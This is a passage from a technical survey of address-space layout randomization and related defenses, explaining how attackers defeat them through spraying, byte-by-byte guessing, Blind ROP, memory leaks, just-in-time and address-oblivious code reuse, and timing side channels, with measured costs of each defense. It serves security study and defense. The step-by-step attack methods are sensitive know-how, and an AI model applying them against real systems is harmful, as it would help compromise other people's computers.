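The oldest method is the no-operation sled, a long row of no-operation instructions that the attacker places before the injected attack code. A jump to any point in the row runs through the rest and reaches the attack. With 127 one-byte instructions, 128 addresses work instead of one, which saves up to 7 bits. The saving is smaller if the layout varies in steps larger than one byte. For example, PaX shifts the stack in multiples of 16 bytes, so a sled of this length covers only eight positions and saves 3 bits.

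Heap spraying extends the method to a large part of memory. A script on a web page can make the visitor's browser create a huge number of objects, each consisting of a sled and a copy of the attack instructions. A jump to a random address then has a good chance of landing in one of them. Evans and colleagues write that a well-built heap spray often succeeds on the first attempt.

Non-executable memory stops sleds, but attackers can also spray data. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues, 2024), a study of ASLR in current desktop systems, describes a case from 2023. The security company Qualys exploited a flaw, known as Looney Tunables, in the part of libc that loads libraries when a Linux program starts. The attack redirects a pointer that normally leads to a list of directories to search for libraries. The pointer must instead lead to text in the program's environment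 variables, which are settings chosen by whoever starts the program.

That text could be in any of millions of places, but Linux accepts up to 6 megabytes of environment variables, so the attacker can repeat the same text across about 1,500 memory pages. This raises the chance of success to 1 in 4,096 per attempt. At 300 attempts per second, the attacker gains administrator rights after about 14 seconds on average.

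### Guessing one byte at a time

Guessing also becomes much easier if the attacker can check each part of a guess separately. A four-byte key has 2^32 possible values, more than four billion. If the server's reaction reveals whether the first byte is right, the attacker needs at most 256 probes to find it, and can then find the next byte the same way. The whole key takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes.

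Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) used this approach in *Where's the FEEB?* against instruction-set randomization, which decodes every instruction with a secret key before running it. The attacker injects a very short instruction, encoded with a guess at the matching part of the key, and observes what happens.

One version injects a one-byte return instruction. With most flaws this does not work, because the return crashes the server, just as a wrong guess does. Another version injects a two-byte instruction that jumps to itself. If the guess is right, the server goes into an endless loop, which an attacker on the network can tell apart from a crash.

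The key in RISE can be as long as the program, but the attacker needs only part of it. Sovarel and colleagues packaged a worm with a tiny interpreter, a program that carries out commands stored as data. The processor decodes only the interpreter's own instructions, so 100 bytes of the key were enough. Their attacks could infect a protected server in about six minutes.

Attackers can recover a memory address in the same way if a server forks child processes that keep its memory layout. Suppose an attacker sends input exactly one byte too long for the buffer, so that it overwrites only the first stored byte of the return address. If the new byte equals the old one, the server answers normally. Otherwise, the child process most likely crashes. After at most 256 probes, the attacker knows this byte and can add another byte to the input to guess the next one.

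An address on a 64-bit computer fills eight bytes, so an attacker who can guess it one byte at a time needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 probes. Guessing all 28 random bits at once would take 134 million probes on average. At 150 probes per second, the byte-by-byte attack takes at most 14 seconds, while guessing all the bits at once takes about ten days on average. A busy server could not tolerate a crash limit strict enough to make 2,048 probes take years.

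*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) presents Blind ROP, a form of return-oriented programming for attackers who have no copy of the target program and learn about it mainly from crashes. The method requires a stack buffer overflow and a service that restarts after a crash.

The attacker sends the server to one unknown address after another and notes whether the connection crashes, continues or hangs, which gives clues about the instructions at each address. Once the attacker has found enough gadgets to make the server send its own program code over the network, the attacker can search that code for more gadgets. According to a summary of *Hacking Blind* (2016), a 2,000-line automated tool called Braille took between a few minutes and 20 minutes to get from a first crash to full command access.

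Blind ROP also undermines one argument for software diversity, because attackers can study even a unique copy through the network if the server restarts with the same code after each crash.

### How many bits current systems provide

Binosi and colleagues measured the entropy of Linux, Windows 11 and macOS by running a test program repeatedly and recording where about 60 different objects ended up in memory. They collected more than four million samples for each of two Linux versions and restarted a Mac about 5,500 times. They used Shannon's definition of entropy, which also takes into account how evenly a system uses the available positions:

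H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

Here, p_i is the probability that the object is at position i. If all 2^n positions are equally likely, H equals n. If some are more likely than others, H is lower. On Windows, for example, some objects are more often near the middle of their range than at its ends, just as two dice add up to 7 more often than to 2 or 12. An attacker would try the middle first.

The table gives the results for the two places where attackers look for gadgets.

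| System | Main program | Libraries | New layout for libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, kernel 5.17 | 28.9 bits | 28.8 bits | At every program start |
| Linux, kernel 6.4 | 28.8 bits | 28.9 bits, but 19.0 for a library over 2 MB | At every program start |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 bits | 19.0 bits | At every restart of the computer |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 processor | 11.6 bits | 15.6 bits (12.2 in one passage) | At every restart of the computer |

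These systems all fall well short of the 40 bits that Shacham and colleagues expected from 64-bit computers. Programs on a 64-bit PC can use only 47 bits of an address, and page alignment fixes 12 of them, which leaves at most 35 to randomize. The operating system must also leave room for the stack and the heap to grow. Apple's M1 processor uses larger pages, which fix another two bits.

On Windows and macOS, libraries stay at the same addresses in all programs until the next restart. An attacker who can already run a program on the computer can therefore look up the addresses in that program's memory instead of guessing them.

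The kernel, the core of the operating system, has even less entropy than most programs. *Oreo* (2024), a paper on protecting ASLR, lists the entropy of the Linux kernel's code as 9 bits, because Linux chooses among about 500 positions for it. Repeated guessing is less practical against the kernel, though, because a wrong guess is likely to crash the whole computer.

To test their figure of 19 bits for large Linux libraries, Binosi and colleagues attacked sudo, a program that lets permitted users run commands as administrator. They installed an old version with a known flaw on Ubuntu with kernel 6.4. Linux picks a new random memory layout each time sudo starts, so they expected an average of 2^19, or 524,288, attempts. Over 500 runs, the attack took an average of 555,765 attempts and 33 minutes. With eight attacks running in parallel, the first success came after about four minutes. A limit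 on crashes of network services would not have affected the attack, because the attacker started sudo locally.

Binosi and colleagues recommend at least 24 bits of entropy for programs and libraries and consider 30 or more good. Their minimum of 24 seems too low, because at their reference rate of 300 attempts per second, an attacker can make 2^24 attempts in less than 16 hours. Making 2^30 attempts takes about 41 days.

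### How Linux lost nine bits

The drop from 28 to 19 bits was a side effect of a change meant to make Linux faster. PC processors support pages of 2 megabytes as well as the usual 4,096 bytes, and the larger pages can speed up large programs. Since version 5.18, the kernel has placed files of 2 megabytes or more at addresses that are multiples of 2 megabytes so that it can use the larger pages. This fixes the last 21 bits of the address instead of the last 12, so nine bits that used to be random no longer are.

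In *ASLRn't*, the blogger zolutal demonstrated the effect by starting a small program 1,000 times. The last 21 bits of libc's address were zero every time, compared with only the last 12 bits of a smaller library's address. The change also makes partial overwrites more powerful, because an attacker can now replace two bytes of a library address, rather than one, without guessing.

Linux gives 32-bit programs only 8 random bits by default. The new alignment removed all 8 for large libraries, so libc started at the same address on every run. One of Ubuntu's automatic tests caught this, but the report was public for more than a year before many people noticed it.

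The kernel's developers fixed the 32-bit case by no longer forcing the alignment on 32-bit systems (BellSoft, *CVE-2024-26621*, 2024). Will Dormann tested the fix in July 2024 and reported on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) that it worked for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels, but that 32-bit kernels still loaded large libraries at a single address. Weimer (2024), in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, replied that the individual parts of the current libc are all smaller than 2 megabytes, so libc cannot use large pages anyway. The alignment therefore reduced libc's entropy without making it faster.

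For 64-bit programs, the remedy is to randomize more bits. Aquini, in *mm*, proposed a kernel build option that would set the number of random bits to the maximum. Torvalds (2024), in *hotfixes for 6.10-rc5*, rejected it in June. He objected to adding another setting that ordinary users could not understand, and noted that the 32-bit problem already had a better solution. He called the default of 28 bits on 64-bit PCs "presumably plenty", but alignment reduces that to 19 for large libraries.

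Linux distributions can still raise the number of random bits. With 32 bits, a large library keeps 23 instead of 19, so guessing its address takes 16 times as long. According to zolutal, Ubuntu decided to do this for 24.04. In 2025, a user pointed out in Arch Linux's *6.14.7.arch2-1* that the new kernel's configuration had gone from 32 bits back to 28, and from 16 to 8 for 32-bit programs.

Less common processors can have much weaker defaults. Zhang (2026), in *MIPS*, noted that Linux randomized only 12 bits on 64-bit MIPS processors. An earlier change had cut this from 16 because its author miscalculated the effect of the page size. With 12 bits, an attacker can try all 4,096 possibilities within a day, even if each attempt takes 20 seconds. Zhang proposed a new minimum of 18 bits and made a similar proposal (2026) for LoongArch, a Chinese processor family with the same default.

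## Keeping the layout secret: information leaks and just-in-time code reuse

An attacker has to guess a program's layout only if nothing reveals it. In many attacks, the attacker first uses another flaw to read part of the program's memory, then needs few or no guesses.

### What a single address reveals

ASLR shifts everything in a memory area by the same amount, so anyone who learns one address in the area can work out all the others. Suppose that, in the attacker's own copy of the program, the library function that starts other programs is at 8400 and a certain return address on the stack is 8450. The attacker gets the victim's copy to reveal the same return address, which turns out to be 11450:

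shift = 11450 − 8450 = 3000

In the victim's copy, the function is therefore at 8400 + 3000 = 11400, and the gadgets at 8610 and 9075 have moved to 11610 and 12075. The attacker adds 3000 to every library address in a prepared exploit, and the exploit works on the first attempt.

An attacker who learns one address in a library can subtract its known offset to find where the library was loaded, and this is as easy with 40 random bits as with 16. By 2013, according to Snow and colleagues, many of the most sophisticated exploits used a script in a web page or document to read one address from a library and adjust a ready-made template to match.

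The stack, the heap and the libraries shift independently, so a library address does not directly reveal where the stack is. However, each area contains pointers to the others. The stack, for instance, holds return addresses into code and pointers to data on the heap. An attacker who can read more than one value can often follow these pointers from area to area.

### Flaws that leak addresses

Format-string bugs are one common source of leaked addresses. C programs print text with functions such as printf, which fills in the placeholders in a format string with values the programmer supplies. If a programmer passes a visitor's text to printf as the format string, the visitor can include placeholders that have no matching values. For these, printf prints whatever comes next on the stack, which may include a return address. Another kind of placeholder makes printf treat a value as an address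 and print the text stored there. A visitor who can also choose that value can read memory in many other places.

Snow and colleagues put such a bug into a browser plugin that they wrote for testing. They used the versions of the printing functions that Microsoft calls secure, and the compiler gave no warning. Windows' protection against format-string attacks only stopped those that write to memory.

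In a buffer over-read, a program reads past the end of a buffer, whereas in a buffer overflow it writes past the end. In the example from the first section, a 16-byte buffer for a user's name was at addresses 5000 to 5015, and the return address came directly after it. Suppose the program sends the name back to the user but lets the user say how long it is. A user who claims that the name has 20 bytes receives all 16 bytes of the buffer and the four bytes of the return address.

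An attacker can also use an overflow to create an over-read, as Snow and colleagues did with a known flaw in Internet Explorer 8. Their script placed three objects in a row on the heap: a buffer, a text string, and the object representing a button on the page. Overflowing the buffer replaced the string's recorded length with a very large number. The script could then request the "character" at almost any distance from the start of the string, and the browser returned whatever was in memory there.

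At this point, the script could read memory only at a chosen distance from the string, because the string's own address was unknown. The button object solved this problem because it contained its own address. If the object begins 120 bytes after the start of the string and its address is 7000, the string starts at 6880. To read address 8400, the script reads the string at position 8400 − 6880 = 1520. The button object also contained function pointers, which gave the script its first address inside the browser's code.

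### Building the attack on the spot

Fine-grained randomization makes the subtraction far less useful. If the functions in a library are in random order, an attacker with the leaked address 11450 learns where one instruction is, but not where to find a function that used to be nearby. Snow and colleagues objected that this reasoning assumes the attacker gets only one leak. In practice, an attacker can often trigger the same flaw thousands of times and read the randomized code itself.

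They called the resulting attack just-in-time code reuse, after the just-in-time compilers that translate a program while it runs. It assumes a strong defense: memory is non-executable wherever it can be, and every program start brings a new order of functions and blocks, different registers and a new place for each instruction. The attacker needs a flaw that can repeatedly reveal the byte at a chosen address and a single pointer to some piece of code. The attacker also needs a way to run the search on the victim's computer, such as the script engine of a browser or document reader. The attack then proceeds in five steps:

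1. The script reads the page of memory around the first code address. Memory comes in whole pages, so the rest of this page must exist and reading it cannot crash the program.
2. The script translates the page's bytes back into instructions and looks for calls and jumps to other pages. If an instruction at 11450 jumps 9,000 bytes ahead, for example, there must be code at 20450. The script reads that page too, finds more calls and jumps in it, and continues from there.
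3. In the pages it has read, the script looks for calls to two Windows functions, one that loads a library and one that finds a function by name. These two are enough to reach any other Windows function.
4. The script searches the same pages for gadgets and sorts them by what they do, such as copying a register or adding two numbers.
5. The attacker has written the attack as a short list of function calls. The script translates this list into a chain of the gadgets it has found and then uses the original flaw to start the chain.

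The second step matters because most of a program's addresses are empty. A program on 32-bit Windows can typically address up to 3 gigabytes but uses less than a few hundred megabytes, so an attacker reading at random would soon hit an empty address and crash the program. Following calls and jumps avoids this because they lead only to addresses that contain code.

The choice of functions in the third step also makes the attack more reliable. Exploits usually called a Windows function that makes injected instructions executable, but Snow and colleagues found only 15 calls to it in all the code Internet Explorer had loaded. They found 340 calls to the function that loads libraries and 391 to the one that looks up names.

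### How well just-in-time code reuse worked

The attack on Internet Explorer 8 collected 301 pages of code from a single starting point. Snow and colleagues tested whether this was luck by saving a copy of the browser's memory and repeating the search from each of its 7,398 code pages. More than half of these led to over 300 pages. The tool could build a working chain from 78 percent of the starting pages, and from 67 percent it also found the gadget that many exploits need to point the processor at the chain.

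The time depended mostly on how fast the flaw could reveal memory:

| Target | Means of reading memory | Pages per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7 | Real flaw, by way of the string's length | 3.3 | 22.5 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8 | Format-string bug in the test plugin | 22.4 | 15.4 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8 | Function in the test plugin that returns one byte | 84 | 2.3 seconds |

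Only the first row describes an attack on a flaw in a released browser. No exploit for Internet Explorer 10 was public at the time, so Snow and colleagues supplied the flaws themselves. Even 22.5 seconds is short enough that a visitor could still be on the page, but closing the browser sooner ends the attack.

Their test against fine-grained randomization was less complete. They used a tool that reorders and replaces instructions inside a program. Its developers had reported that it removed about 10 percent of useful gadgets and probably broke another 80 percent. The programs they tried to randomize with it crashed, so they compared the original and randomized versions of 52 libraries that Internet Explorer commonly loads. The randomized libraries contained slightly more usable gadgets, because changing the instructions creates new gadgets as well as removing old ones. The developers' figures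 had counted only gadgets that an attacker could find in advance in another copy.

This comparison shows that randomized code still provides enough gadgets, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a randomized browser. Such an attack might also have needed a better way to find calls to the two Windows functions. The tool recognized these calls by fixed patterns of instructions, which would fail if the randomization rewrote the instructions around each call. Snow and colleagues expected looser patterns to solve this, as they do for antivirus programs that look for disguised viruses.

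The number of possible layouts matters little to an attacker who can read memory. The functions in a 500-function library can be arranged in 500! orders, or almost 3,800 bits of entropy, so nobody could guess the complete order. But if the library fills 200 pages, an attacker who reads 84 pages per second can read all of it in less than three seconds, whatever the order. Each additional random bit doubles the work of guessing a layout but adds almost nothing to the work of reading it. Finer shuffling still helps against an attacker who obtains only one or two addresses.

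### Code that a program can run but not read

Defenders could change the layout before an attacker finished reading it, but most early defenses tried to stop the attacker from reading it at all.

*Oxymoron* (Backes and Nürnberger, 2014) defends against the second step of just-in-time code reuse, in which the attacker's script follows calls from page to page. It replaces the address in each call with a number, such as "entry 4", and the processor looks up the address in a table whose location the program cannot read. An attacker who reads a page therefore finds no addresses of other pages in it. The slowdown was only 2.7 percent.

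Oxymoron also solved the memory problem of fine-grained schemes. Its pages contain the same bytes wherever they are loaded, so programs can share them even if their order differs from program to program. On an ordinary Ubuntu desktop with no applications open, this kind of sharing saved 1,388 megabytes.

Other researchers soon defeated Oxymoron by collecting addresses from data instead of code, which Crane, Liebchen and colleagues call indirect disclosure in *Readactor*. The addresses can come from return addresses on the stack or from the function tables of C++ objects. In Internet Explorer 8, the researchers found 144 pointers from such tables, leading to 74 different pages of code. Those pages contained enough gadgets for an attack, so the attacker never had to follow a call from one page to the next.

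A more direct solution is to let the processor run code but not read it as data. Processors of the time had no ordinary setting for this, because any page that a program could execute was also readable. *You Can Run but You Can't Read* (Backes, Holz and colleagues, 2014) imitates such a setting in software. Its modified operating system marks the program's code pages as absent. When the program tries to use one, the processor interrupts it and indicates to the operating system whether the program was running an instruction or reading data. The operating system makes the page available and lets the program continue if it was running an instruction, but ends the program if it was reading data.

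An attacker can read a page while the program is running the code in it, because the page has to be available then. Stopping the program each time it moves to another page would be slow, so the system keeps the last few pages available. Keeping more of them makes the program faster but exposes more code. The average slowdown was 2.2 percent on Linux and 3.4 percent on Windows. *No-Execute-After-Read* (2016) reports that this system does not prevent just-in-time code reuse.

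Crane and colleagues avoided the exposed pages by using a processor feature that Intel introduced in late 2008 for virtual machines. The feature adds a second set of permissions for each page, which allows code to be executed without being read, so no code page is ever readable. Braden, Crane and colleagues later removed the need for this feature by altering the addresses a program loads data from so that they cannot point to code.

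### Destroying code once someone reads it

Making code unreadable is difficult without the program's source code, because the program has to read any data stored among its instructions, and no tool can always tell data from instructions.

Two systems, Heisenbyte and NEAR, therefore let a program read its code but not execute what it has read. Reading a byte from a code page returns the correct value, but if the program later tries to execute that byte, the processor gets a meaningless one instead. Legitimate data stored between the instructions still works because programs never execute it, while a gadget stops working once an attacker has read it. In Heisenbyte, these destructive reads slowed programs by 16.5 percent on average, and the virtual-machine features it relies on added 1.8 percent.

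If a defense destroys code when it is read, an attacker can read one copy of the code and use the same gadgets in another. This works because programs often load the same code into memory more than once, according to a summary of the attack in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues, 2017). *Return to the Zombie Gadgets*, which describes the attack, treats it as a sign of how hard it is to stop attackers from running disclosed code in programs whose source code is unavailable.

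### Hiding where pointers lead

Making code unreadable does not prevent indirect disclosure. Suppose a defense shuffles whole functions but leaves the instructions inside each function in place. The attacker finds the return address 31290 on the stack and knows from another copy of the program that it always points 50 bytes into a certain function. The function therefore starts at 31240, and the attacker can calculate the position of every gadget in it without reading the target's code.

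Shuffling individual instructions would prevent this, but it scatters code that normally runs together, which slows execution. Crane and colleagues chose to hide the pointers instead. For each function whose address the program stores in data, their compiler, Readactor, creates a trampoline, which is a single jump to the function, located in unreadable memory. The program stores the trampoline's address in place of the function's address, and Readactor handles return addresses similarly. The trampolines are shuffled independently of the functions, so an attacker who reads a trampoline's address learns nothing about where the function is.

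Readactor slowed a standard set of test programs by 6.4 percent on average. It also worked for Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is based on, including the code it generates from scripts while running. Crane and colleagues had not yet hidden the pointers that C++ uses to handle errors.

### Using a pointer without knowing where it leads

An attacker does not need to know a function's real address if the program accepts the trampoline's address in its place. Rudd and colleagues, including several of Readactor's developers, used this to build an attack they called address-oblivious code reuse.

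Suppose the function from the running example is now at 31270 and its trampoline is at 52040. While the attacker's own, unprotected copy of the program is using this function, a certain place on the stack contains 8400. In the victim's copy, the same place contains 52040, so the attacker concludes that 52040 leads to the same function. The attacker never learns the address 31270, but can still reach the function by writing 52040 over some other pointer, because the program will jump to the trampoline, which jumps to the function. This resembles a deputy attack, in which the program itself translates the attacker's data into the randomized form.

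The stack changes so quickly that an attacker may read it at the wrong moment, so Rudd and colleagues found a way to freeze part of the program. Web servers such as Nginx often use several threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time. The standard C library makes a thread wait when a certain value in memory is set, and an attacker can use one thread to set that value and freeze another. To recognize the function that opens files, the researchers requested a web page with a unique made-up name and stopped the thread repeatedly until that name appeared in the data on its stack. This took fewer than 50 stops on average.

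Freezing a thread makes the attack easier but is not essential. In 2,500 samples of Nginx's stack taken over 10 seconds, about 12 showed the program opening a file. Rudd and colleagues found that an attacker could still identify these moments without error by repeating the measurement.

The attacker also has to call several functions in a row, but the program returns to its normal work after each call. Rudd and colleagues used loops already in the program to chain the calls. In Nginx, a thread repeatedly takes a task from a list, and each task specifies a function to call and the data to pass to it. By adding fake tasks to the list, the attacker makes the thread call chosen functions one after another. Shuffling instructions or registers does not break this chain, because it consists of whole functions called in the program's normal way.

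With these methods, Rudd and colleagues took over Nginx in two ways and the Apache web server in one, all with Readactor's full protection turned on. The attacks require flaws in the server that let an attacker both read and write memory. The researchers cited real flaws in both servers, found in 2013 and 2014, as examples.

They also found ways to read code that was meant to be unreadable. The processor checks permissions when a program reads memory, but disk drives and network cards can access memory directly, without this check. An attacker can change a stored setting so that the program uses this direct access to write a file, then make the program copy its own code into that file. Of 16 popular web servers and databases, 10 stored such a setting where an attacker could change it. Linux also provides a special file through which a process can read its own memory regardless of permissions,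 and many standard tools need the group of files it belongs to.

Rudd and colleagues concluded that it is almost impossible to prevent every kind of leak, and they recommended enforcing rules rather than randomizing further. With control-flow integrity, for example, a program checks before each indirect jump whether the destination is one the programmer could have intended. But enforcement can slow programs down. One scheme, which attaches a cryptographic code to each pointer so that an attacker cannot copy it to another place, slowed test programs by 52 percent on average.

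### Hiding real pointers among decoys

In *R2C*, Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023) concluded instead that address-oblivious code reuse works because defenses such as Readactor shuffle the code but leave much of the data in predictable places. Their compiler, also named R2C, randomizes both and adds decoys.

Around each return address on the stack, R2C places a number of false return addresses, ten in the tested version. They look like real ones but lead to traps, so an attacker who uses one reveals the attack. If there are R decoys, a random choice finds the real address with probability 1/(R + 1). For n return addresses, the probability is

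(1 / (R + 1))^n

With ten decoys and four addresses, this is (1/11)^4, or one in 14,641.

The decoys have to behave like real return addresses as well as look like them. A real return address is the same every time the program makes a particular call. If R2C chose new decoys each time, the more frequent randomization would make the real address easier to find, because an attacker could compare two readings of the stack and pick out the one value that had not changed. R2C therefore reuses the same decoys whenever a particular call is repeated, and uses different decoys for different calls as far as possible.

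R2C also adds decoy heap pointers to the stack, between zero and five per function. They point to pages that the program is not allowed to read, so following one causes an error that can alert the defender. If an attacker has read ten stack frames containing 25 real heap pointers, those frames will also contain about 25 decoys on average, and a pointer picked at random will be a decoy about half the time.

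R2C slowed programs by an average of 6.6 to 8.5 percent, depending on the computer. Web servers handled 3 to 4 percent fewer requests on AMD processors and 12 to 13 percent fewer on an Intel processor, and they needed about twice as much memory. R2C could compile Chromium, which has almost 32 million lines of code, after a change to a single file. These measurements leave out the overhead of making code unreadable. R2C requires unreadable code, but Berlakovich and Brunthaler could not test the two together. They expect the overhead to be negligible with hardware support.

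The figure of one in 14,641 does not hold for a server that restarts with the same layout after a crash. Berlakovich and Brunthaler acknowledge that an attacker could overwrite the possible return addresses one at a time and see whether the server crashes, which happens only when the overwritten address is the real one. The attacker therefore needs at most ten probes for each return address, or 40 for all four, and none of these probes jumps to a trap. The researchers suggest drawing a new layout at each restart, or having the program check some of its decoys for changes.

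R2C therefore addresses Rudd and colleagues' specific attack better than their general argument. It removes the predictable positions the attack relied on, but it must still keep real pointers in readable memory and depends on attackers being unable to tell them from decoys. Its security claims also rest largely on an analysis of the steps an attacker would have to take.

### Leaks without a flaw in the program

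An attacker who can already run a program on the victim's computer can sometimes find addresses by measuring time. Processors work faster by keeping a record of what they did recently, and different programs often share these records. If one program can detect traces that another has left in them, the record is a side channel. Three such records can reveal addresses:

- The cache holds copies of recently used memory. An attacker fills part of it with data, lets the victim run, and then checks which data has become slow to load. The victim must have used addresses that share those places in the cache.
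- The branch predictor remembers where recent jumps led, so that the processor can start on the next instructions early. It often identifies a jump by only some of the bits in its address. If one of the attacker's own jumps becomes slower or faster after the victim has run, the two jumps probably have those bits in common.
- The translation records show where in the computer's physical memory each of a program's addresses leads. The processor can reuse a recent translation quickly, but it has to search through tables for an address that leads nowhere.

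The attacker needs no programming error in the victim and does not read its memory. A wrong guess takes a little time but causes no crash, so limiting the number of crashes does not help either.

Learning the layout without guessing is especially important when attacking the kernel, where a wrong guess risks crashing the whole computer. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation in Intel's Latest* (2025) describes a timing attack on the Linux kernel that uses a new Intel instruction for moving data to a slower part of the cache. An ordinary program can time the instruction at each of the 512 possible kernel addresses. The instruction finishes noticeably sooner at the kernel's actual address.

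On Ubuntu 24.04, the attack found the kernel's location in memory in 2.49 milliseconds on average and was right 99.8 percent of the time. This removes the 9 bits of entropy that would otherwise make a kernel flaw harder to exploit. The attacker still needs such a flaw to take control of the computer.

The time this attack takes would grow in proportion to the number of possible positions. At the same speed, testing 2^28 positions would take about 22 minutes, while guessing over a network at 150 probes per second would take ten days on average.

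Cloud computers can also leak addresses between customers when, to save memory, they keep only one copy of pages with identical contents, as some systems do. Writing to a merged page takes longer because the system must first make a new copy. An attacker can therefore recreate one of the victim's pages, filling in a guess for the unknown address. If writing to the page is slow, the system had merged the two pages and the guess was right. Rudd and colleagues cite early work that used this method to find the starting addresses chosen by 64-bit ASLR in a cloud. The method works only for pages that programs can write to, so it does not reveal the contents of code pages.

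The defenses against just-in-time code reuse mostly do not address side channels. Crane and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out such leaks and considered them out of scope, and Berlakovich and Brunthaler also excluded them. Berlakovich and Brunthaler note that side channels do not bypass the hardware protection that makes code unreadable, but that an attacker could use them to learn about the heap, where R2C hides some of its decoys.

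## Deciding how often to change the layout

Most operating systems choose a program's layout when the program or the computer starts, so a server can keep the same one for months. Re-randomization picks a new layout while the service is running. Each change takes processor time, and how much it helps depends on whether the attacker is guessing the layout blindly, learning it piece by piece, or reading it from memory.

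### Changing the layout after every guess

Shacham and colleagues showed that changing the layout after every guess only roughly doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs. With a fixed layout, each wrong guess rules out one possibility, so an attacker facing 2^n possible layouts needs about 2^(n−1) guesses on average. If the layout changes after every guess, a wrong guess rules out nothing, because the next layout may be the one the attacker has just tried. Each guess then has a 1/2^n chance of being right, and the average rises to 2^n.

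Changing the layout after every probe at most doubles the average number of probes an attacker needs, which is what one extra random bit would do. With two random bits, for example, the average rises from 2.5 probes to 4. For the attack on Apache under PaX, the average would rise from 32,768 probes to 65,536, or from under four minutes to just over seven at 150 probes per second. Changing the layout several times between two probes doesn't raise the average further.

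With a fixed layout, an attacker is certain to succeed within 65,536 probes. If the layout keeps changing, the chance of success after that many probes is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^65,536, or about 63 percent.

A server that runs as a single process gets this extra bit automatically, because it crashes on a wrong guess and restarts with a new layout. Shacham and colleagues concluded that guessing is still practical against such servers if entropy is low, and that defenders would do better to add random bits. They acknowledged that frequent changes can limit the damage when a layout leaks in some other way.

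### Keys that an attacker learns piece by piece

The frequency of changes matters much more when the attacker can check parts of the key separately, as in byte-by-byte guessing. Evans and colleagues model a key of b fragments, each with s possible values. The attacker guesses the fragments in order and can tell when each is right. The defender changes the key after every m probes, which forces the attacker to start again from the first fragment.

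Suppose a key has two fragments with four possible values each, and it changes after three probes. Finding a fragment takes one, two, three or four probes, all equally likely, so there are 16 equally likely combinations for the two fragments. Only three of them add up to three probes or fewer: 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. The attacker therefore has a 3/16 chance of finding both fragments before the key changes.

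In general, there are s^b equally likely combinations. Each one that fits into m probes corresponds to a choice of which b of the m probes are the successful ones, and there are C(m, b) such choices ("m choose b"). If m is no greater than s, the chance of success with one key is

P = C(m, b) / s^b

The chapter by Evans and colleagues has a different denominator, but the probabilities add up to 1 only if the denominator is s^b. The attacker needs 1/P keys on average, or about m/P probes.

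Evans and colleagues apply the model to a four-byte key, with b = 4 and s = 256. If the key never changes, each byte takes 128.5 probes on average, or 514 for all four. If it changes every 100 probes, C(100, 4) is 3,921,225 and s^b is 4,294,967,296, so the attacker succeeds with about one key in 1,095. The table gives the averages for the intervals they considered, with times calculated at 150 probes per second.

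| Key changes after | Chance of success per key | Average probes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 18,649 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Changing the key twice as often makes the attack take roughly eight or nine times as long. In the last row of the table, the attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in succession, so checking them separately no longer helps. If the flaw allows it, the attacker would then do better to guess all four bytes at once in each probe, which takes about 4.3 billion probes on average. Re-randomization can therefore restore the full strength of the 32-bit key but cannot add much to it.

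Evans and colleagues consider changing the layout every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon exceeds 90 percent. At 150 probes per second, an attacker reaches that level in about 28 minutes if the layout changes every 100 probes, and in four hours if it changes every 50. This delay does little to protect an unattended server, but it may give an operator who watches for crashes enough time to react.

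### Choosing a trigger

A defender usually can't count probes, because they arrive among ordinary requests. The simplest alternative is to change the key at fixed intervals, but the protection this gives depends heavily on the attacker's speed. Evans and colleagues report that instruction-set randomization can change keys every 100 milliseconds with an average slowdown of 14 percent. With keys changing that often, an attacker who sends 150 probes per second can make 15 probes per key and needs 47 million probes, or about three and a half days, to find a four-byte key. An attacker who sends 1,500 probes per second can make 150 per key and needs only about 32,000, which takes 21 seconds.

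The server can also change the key in response to an event. If every wrong guess crashes a process and every crash leads to a new key, the attacker has to guess all four bytes without a mistake, however quickly the probes arrive. The server could also change the key when a program makes a request to the operating system, such as opening a file, or when monitoring software raises an alarm about suspicious traffic. An attacker may find a probe that avoids the trigger, so Evans and colleagues recommend combining events with a timer.

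They summarize the benefit of re-randomization for each of their five attack strategies as follows. The reasons are condensed from their analysis.

| Strategy | Benefit of changing the key | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | None | The attack does not depend on the key |
| Deputy attack | None | The program applies the current key for the attacker |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | At most doubles the expected time | Each guess has the same chance as before |
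| Probing | Possible at a very high rate of change | The attacker uses the leaked information almost immediately |
| Incremental attack | Possibly large | The attacker loses the fragments found so far |

Probing attacks leave the defender little time because software can automatically adapt an exploit to a leaked address. The delay between the leak and the attack is then roughly two network round trips. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the layout has to change within about 40 milliseconds.

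A defender who combines two defenses can change each one less often. If an attacker has to know both the memory layout and the instruction key at once, the defender can alternate between changing the layout and changing the key, so that no combination of the two lasts long. This doesn't work if the attacker can test each defense separately.

### Moving code while a program runs

In 2004, Shacham and colleagues considered it infeasible to re-randomize a running C program. Such a program stores addresses in many places, and these have to change when the code moves. If a function moves from address 8400 to 11400, every stored pointer to 8400 must be updated, but a price or page count that happens to be 8400 must stay the same.

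In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to test six systems that re-randomize a running program: TASR, Shuffler, Remix, CodeArmor, RuntimeASLR and Stabilizer. Remix and CodeArmor were unavailable, a policy restricted access to TASR, and RuntimeASLR and Stabilizer had technical faults. The paper's measurements of live re-randomization therefore cover only Shuffler.

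Shuffler runs in a separate thread alongside the program it protects and keeps changing the order of all the program's functions. Across eight applications, it slowed programs by the following amounts on average:

- 3 percent with a new layout every second;
- 5 percent with a new layout every 100 milliseconds;
- 12 percent with a new layout every 10 milliseconds.

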